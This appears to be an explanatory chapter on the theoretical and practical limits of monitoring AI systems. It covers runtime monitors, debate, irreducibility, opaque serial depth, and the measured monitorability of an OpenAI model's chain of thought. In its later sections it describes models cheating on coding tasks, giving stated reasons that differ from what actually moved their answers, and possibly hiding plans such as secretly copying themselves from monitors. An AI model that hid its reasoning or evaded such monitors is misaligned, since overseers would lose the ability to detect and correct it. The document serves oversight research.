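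Hamlen and colleagues also found that the earlier theory had overestimated what monitors can do. It counted some rules as enforceable even though a monitor would break them by intervening. For example, a monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce the rule that a program must never stop. The theory also included rules whose violations the monitor detects too late. Suppose a program announces that it has finished with a resource, and the operating system gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation, but by then both programs have access.

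According to Hamlen and colleagues, an enforcement mechanism faces fundamental limits whenever it runs on a computational system no more powerful than the one the programs run on. No known computer is more powerful than a Turing machine, so a bigger monitor can't remove these limits for Turing-complete programs. Extra resources can help when a program's memory is finite. A deterministic program with *s* bits of memory and no input must either halt within 2^*s* steps or repeat a state and run forever, so a tool with roughly twice as much memory can determine whether it halts by simulating it and counting its steps. But for a program with 100 bits of memory, the simulation could take about 10^30 steps.

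### Checking can be cheaper than finding

Some rules concern whether an answer is right. Finding the factors of 3,233 took sixteen divisions, but checking that 53 × 61 = 3,233 takes only one multiplication. We also have to check that 53 and 61 are prime, but for numbers this small, dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough.

Factoring a number takes more work than checking its factors, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. There is no known practical way to factor a product of two 300-digit primes, but checking the factors takes only about 90,000 single-digit multiplications and two primality tests, which run in polynomial time. A small monitor can therefore check the factors that a much more powerful system reports and never accept a wrong answer.

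But the guard can multiply the factors only if the system reports them. A tool that looks for unreported factors in the activations may have to recognise them in an unfamiliar encoding. Multiplication can confirm that a reported answer is correct, but it can't rule out that the system computed other answers and didn't report them.

Short checks also aren't available for every claim. A single input can prove that a network sometimes outputs "yes", but most theorists believe there isn't always a short proof that it never does.

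### Questioning a prover that may lie

A conversation can establish more than a single written answer. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look the same to them, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them, shows them again, and asks whether they have switched. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

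The verifier becomes confident of a difference they can't see. They don't have to trust the prover, but the prover must not find out how the coin landed. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier needs only polynomial time and random numbers, though the prover may need unlimited computing power. The method turns the question into equations about polynomials, so it requires a question with an exact formal statement, which rules out questions such as whether a business plan is wise.

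*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that is also meant for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

To analyse this mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. They show that debates with polynomially many turns can also settle every problem in PSPACE. Any such problem is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, that ends in a position the judge accepts". The first debater chooses the first move and each further move, and the second chooses the replies. If the statement is true, the first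 debater can always win, and otherwise the second can.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, chooses a wrong one for her to split again.

| Range that Alice must split | Her claimed total | Her claims for the two halves | True counts | Bob chooses |
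|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks each addition, then checks whether 15 is prime. Alice loses because 15 is not prime. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes 1,000 rounds and still ends with the judge testing a single number.

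The same method works for a long deterministic computation, such as a network's forward pass with fixed numerical rounding. If the forward pass takes a trillion arithmetic operations, Alice states the result and the contents of the computer's memory halfway through, and Bob chooses the half that contains a mistake. After about 40 rounds of halving, their disagreement is down to one operation, which the judge can do by hand. A weak judge could use this to settle what a particular layer's activations are, if neither debater can change an earlier statement.

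In both examples, Bob has to know where the mistake is, so he must be able to count the primes or run the network himself. Debate reduces the computing power the judge needs, but it requires a second powerful system with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. If Bob misses a mistake, or both systems benefit from hiding it, the judge may accept a false answer.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The practical proposal also relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested for each kind of question. The debaters must also be able to show the judge genuine evidence, so they can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a classifier that saw only the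 pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A revealed pixel can't be false, so the experiment didn't test how judges cope with false statements.

Later theoretical work reduces what the debaters and the judge need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited running time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the debate. The number of symbols the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a constant number. These results assume that the judge applies an exact rule without mistakes, which a human judge may not do.

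### Can a tool predict a system without running it?

A monitor acts at the last moment, but operators often want to know in advance what a system will do. Critics of interpretability have argued that this may be impossible for advanced AI, because the quickest way to predict such a system may be to run it. They draw on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no calculation can find its result with substantially less work than running the process itself.

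No shortcut works for every program. Suppose a tool could always predict a program's yes/no output in a thousandth of the time the program takes. Someone could then write a program D that runs the tool on D's own text for up to a million steps and outputs the opposite of the prediction, or "no" if the tool hasn't finished by then. Even if counting the steps made D several times slower, D would finish within a few million steps. The tool would therefore have to finish within a few thousand steps, so D would have the prediction in time and output the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

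Like Rice's theorem, this doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular programs. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time takes *n* steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result immediately. Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible, and the critics argue mainly by analogy with ecosystems and brains.

The main reply is that we rarely need to predict every detail. Anyone who could reliably predict a strong chess engine's moves could play as well as the engine, and most people can't. But we can confidently predict that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, *Prediction* (2010) notes that nobody can follow the paths of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office for more than a few collisions, but physics works because physicists look only for approximate answers.

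The cellular automaton Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. A cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours, read from left to right, are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Given a suitable repeating background pattern, Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, so no tool can answer every question about its future.

Even so, some of its behaviour is easy to predict. Suppose the row starts with finitely many 1s. The cell just to the left of the leftmost 1 has the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The rightmost 1 always stays 1, and the cell just to its right has the pattern 100, so it stays 0. We therefore know, without simulating any steps, that after a million steps the leftmost 1 will be exactly a million cells further left and the rightmost 1 will not have moved.

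*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* looked for such simplifications systematically by replacing blocks of cells with single cells and searching for a simpler rule that describes how the blocks change. Running the original automaton and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping them first and then running the simpler rule. Causal abstraction imposes the same kind of condition on a network and a proposed algorithm. The study found that some irreducible automata become predictable at this coarser level, and *Prediction* reports that rule 110 is one of them.

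These results show that useful predictions are possible even when the details are irreducible, but the predictable facts may not be the ones an operator needs. Someone could write a program that deletes a file only if a particular cell of a rule 110 simulation is 1 after a million steps. Even a question as coarse as whether the program will delete the file then depends on one detail, and there may be no quicker way to answer it than to run the simulation. The prediction about the chess engine is safer because many different sequences of moves lead to a win.

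A monitor that can block deletions doesn't need to predict that cell. It can let the simulation run for a million steps and intervene only if the program then tries to delete the file.

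## How much can a model compute between readable steps?

A monitor that reads a language model's chain of thought can work only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so if a hard task needs more dependent steps than one pass can complete, the model must write intermediate results as text and read them back. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that a system can complete without producing anything readable. This depth limits what a model can work out unseen, but the text it writes may still be dishonest or incomplete.

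### Why some tasks need written steps

In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the token the model writes.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first, and the prompt lists pairs of positions to swap. Swapping 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 2 moves the ball to position 3, then 4, then 2. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order leaves the ball at position 3 instead, so the model can't just count the swaps. With a chain of thought, it can write the ball's position after each swap, and anyone reading the text can see where the ball is without working through the swaps themselves.

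A model that writes nothing can work out the combined effect of the first and second swaps, the third and fourth, and so on, all at the same time, then combine these results in pairs. Each round halves the number of results, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. But a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of rounds, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

We can rule out a better shortcut only if we assume that TC0, which limits what a transformer with logarithmic precision can do without writing, is smaller than a class called NC1. NC1 contains the problems solved by polynomial-size circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that applying a sequence of permutations to five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody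 has proved it. At constant precision, we don't need this assumption, because even tracking two cups requires deciding whether the number of swaps is odd, which AC0 circuits can't do.

We can conclude little from the theorem about lists of practical length, because a million swaps take only twenty rounds. Some tasks are probably much harder to shorten. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. The usual assumption here is that parallel work can't greatly shorten some polynomial-time computations (P ≠ NC).

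Other calculations are long but not serial. The sixteen divisions that find the factors of 3,233 don't depend on one another, so a network could do them in parallel and write nothing until it had the answer.

### Measuring the longest hidden chain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth with circuits because it is often unclear what counts as a layer. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any suitable circuit that computes the same function *f*:

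Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*)).

The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, a giant table listing the output for every input would count as a shallow circuit.

For a model that writes text, the successive forward passes form one large circuit in which some values, usually the tokens, count as readable. Each readable value is computed from earlier readable values, and the opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest such computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has about the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass.

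Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable, so their algorithm calculates an upper bound from the network's own operations:

1. Start at a readable value and trace the computation backwards.
2. Count each operation on one or two numbers as 1. Count a sum of *n* numbers as log₂ *n*, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.
3. At each operation, add its depth to the largest depth among its inputs.
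4. Stop at earlier readable values, and report the largest total.

In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output, the first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth, for a multiplication and a ReLU. The second adds 4, for a multiplication, two levels of addition and a ReLU. The output adds 3, for a multiplication and two levels of addition, so the bound is 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, and wrote a program that calculates looser bounds in seconds.

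| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Much of the depth counted in the bound of 11,662 comes from adding up products, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can reason for 11,662 steps. Input length has little effect on the bound, and doubling the input adds only 20 for the largest model.

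The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had about as many active weights as Gemma 3 12B, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. But the model had only 28 layers. Scaling the program's figure for Gemma 3 12B down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the number of layers may account for most of the difference.

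### What counts as readable?

The result depends heavily on which values count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the value alone. The other is whether training made the value resemble human writing, without also pushing it strongly to serve some other purpose. They acknowledge that both tests require judgement.

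*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that developers can apply before training a model. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, such as prose or code. Under these rules, developers must not add new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or lists of activations. They also must not change the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data, or train it by passing gradients back through the tokens.

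These rules exclude a trick with verbalisers. A developer could train a natural language autoencoder to turn a model's activations into long texts and back, then insert it between reasoning steps. Each step would seem to read and write prose, but the prose would only encode the activations.

Under these rules, a chain of thought counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that developers can calculate in advance. So a low depth by their definition doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the chain of thought.

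Their circuits also use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. One gate can then do the work of several, so their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. The network is the same, so depths are comparable only if they come from the same definition. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* activations per layer and an input of *S* tokens, their measure is roughly

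*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

With 100 layers, 16,384 activations and about a million tokens, this gives a depth of 9,300. Doubling the number of activations raises it to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that the depth of standard transformers will double only every three to four years if current trends continue.

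The measure can exaggerate what a model can do. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from repeatedly normalising groups of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition, because such a simple procedure can't support dangerous reasoning.

The two approaches can also differ on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over several steps, and passes hidden numbers from step to step alongside the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that future models of this kind may not. Sheffield and colleagues count the hidden numbers as unreadable, which gives the model a high depth. They acknowledge that interpretability tools can often decode these numbers, but doubt that such tools will fully replace readable text.

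### Loops over hidden states

A model can increase its opaque serial depth by passing activations from one step to the next without turning them into text. The table shows how this depth grows in the architectures Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of activations per layer, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of hidden reasoning steps. The last column ignores constant factors and uses the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B at its maximum input length, with 1,000 hidden steps.

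| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 650 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 330,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in activations | *LK*(log *T* + log *D*) | 650,000 |
| Model with unreadable long-term memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | None |
| Text diffusion, if every intermediate text is readable | Same as one pass | 650 |

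The third row describes methods such as Meta's COCONUT, which feeds the activations from the end of one pass into the start of the next. With 1,000 such steps, a model could follow the ball through 1,000 swaps, one at a time, and write only the final position.

The recurrent row is an upper bound, and some recurrent networks are much shallower. Mamba, for example, usually updates its hidden state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can combine the updates in parallel, much as a model can combine swaps in pairs. So Sheffield and colleagues give it only a moderately greater depth than a similar transformer.

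A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, which lets developers add depth without adding weights. Running the whole network *k* times multiplies its depth by *k*. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than existing models, because 60 layers that run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers that run once.

In an ordinary looped transformer, the hidden chain of computation ends when the model writes a token. One variant lets the early loops for a new token read activations from the late loops of previous tokens. The chain can then continue from token to token, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the model still writes words.

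Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the method further. Sheffield and colleagues report that Pachocki also said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

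### Long-term memory and slow loops

Hidden chains can also continue from one run to the next. Suppose an agent stores activations at the end of each week and loads them at the start of the next. After a year, a chain of reasoning could have passed through 52 runs without appearing as text. Both definitions count the whole chain. If the agent stores readable notes instead, the chain ends at each note and the depth doesn't increase.

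Sheffield and colleagues worry less about slow loops like this than about fast ones, and they describe an alternative definition that would exempt loops taking about a day or a week per step. Their main definition includes these loops because a model that repeatedly stores and retrieves information nobody can read still seems dangerous to them.

They treat changes to a model's weights similarly. Ordinary training doesn't add to the depth, even if it continues after release, because they consider it separate from the model's reasoning. But some systems update their weights many times while working on a single task. Those updates do add to the depth, because they can carry hidden information from one step to the next.

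### Why a deeper system may be harder to monitor

Sheffield and colleagues expect that many of the most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as secretly running copies of itself, would require it to develop and revise a plan. A shallow system would have to do much of this planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could find it, while a deep system could do more of it in its activations.

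A deep system might still describe its plans in words, but it wouldn't need to. Developers often train models in ways that discourage visible signs of bad intentions. Sheffield and colleagues think such training is more likely to remove the signs from the text when the model can reason elsewhere. They also expect interpretability tools to work less well on deep systems, which could learn to follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have.

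This is an argument about what is likely, not an experimental result. It also doesn't rule out harmful actions that need little planning, such as deleting a file.

Even when a task does need written steps, the text may be misleading. To follow the ball through a long enough list of swaps, a model has to pass some information about the swaps through the text, but not necessarily in a form a reader would recognise. The text also doesn't have to give the real reasons for a decision. If a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, it may do so within one forward pass, and the chain of thought can then give a different reason.

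### How much fits in one pass

Depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can do without writing, so researchers have to measure its actual performance. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models without a chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The best models' horizon had doubled about once a year for six years, and GPT-5.5's was just over three minutes. The median forecast was that the best models' horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with considerable uncertainty.

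Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve half of the tasks for which an older model, o3-mini, needed at least 1,500 tokens of reasoning. A long chain of thought from one model therefore doesn't show that every model has to write those steps.

The UK AI Security Institute measured a much larger increase for Astra, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Without a chain of thought, Astra's horizon on competition mathematics was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The tests also used different questions from Gould and Ward's, so the result doesn't show that their forecast for 2030 has already come true.

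More depth may have contributed to this increase, but it probably doesn't explain the longer trend. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models grew little in recent years, while the best models' horizons kept doubling. Models seem to have learned to do more within a similar depth, so the amount of hidden reasoning could change even if depth doesn't.

### Measured monitorability

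OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote there.

To measure monitorability, OpenAI had each model perform tasks and used a second model, the monitor, to answer a question about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw the chain of thought, the actions and final answers, or both. OpenAI scored it on how reliably it recognised when the behaviour was present and when it was absent.

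Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, although the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw the chain of thought together with the actions and answers also generally did worse on Astra. Monitors that saw only the actions and answers did better on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of this to flaws in the tests. Across the suite, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than monitors that couldn't.

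Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence. Some were empty or nearly empty. This fits the finding that Astra can do more without writing. But in two kinds of test, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. In these cases, changing the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

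The UK AI Security Institute found that people could generally understand Astra's chain of thought, but it was more compressed than in earlier models and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. The institute did not complete its planned tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. This supports the argument that hard tasks force a model to write something informative, but fewer tasks are now hard enough to do so.

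The cause of the decline in monitorability is uncertain. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and says that this control increased during reinforcement learning. Architecture could still have contributed to the decline in monitorability, and Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible cause. The public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of depth from that of training.
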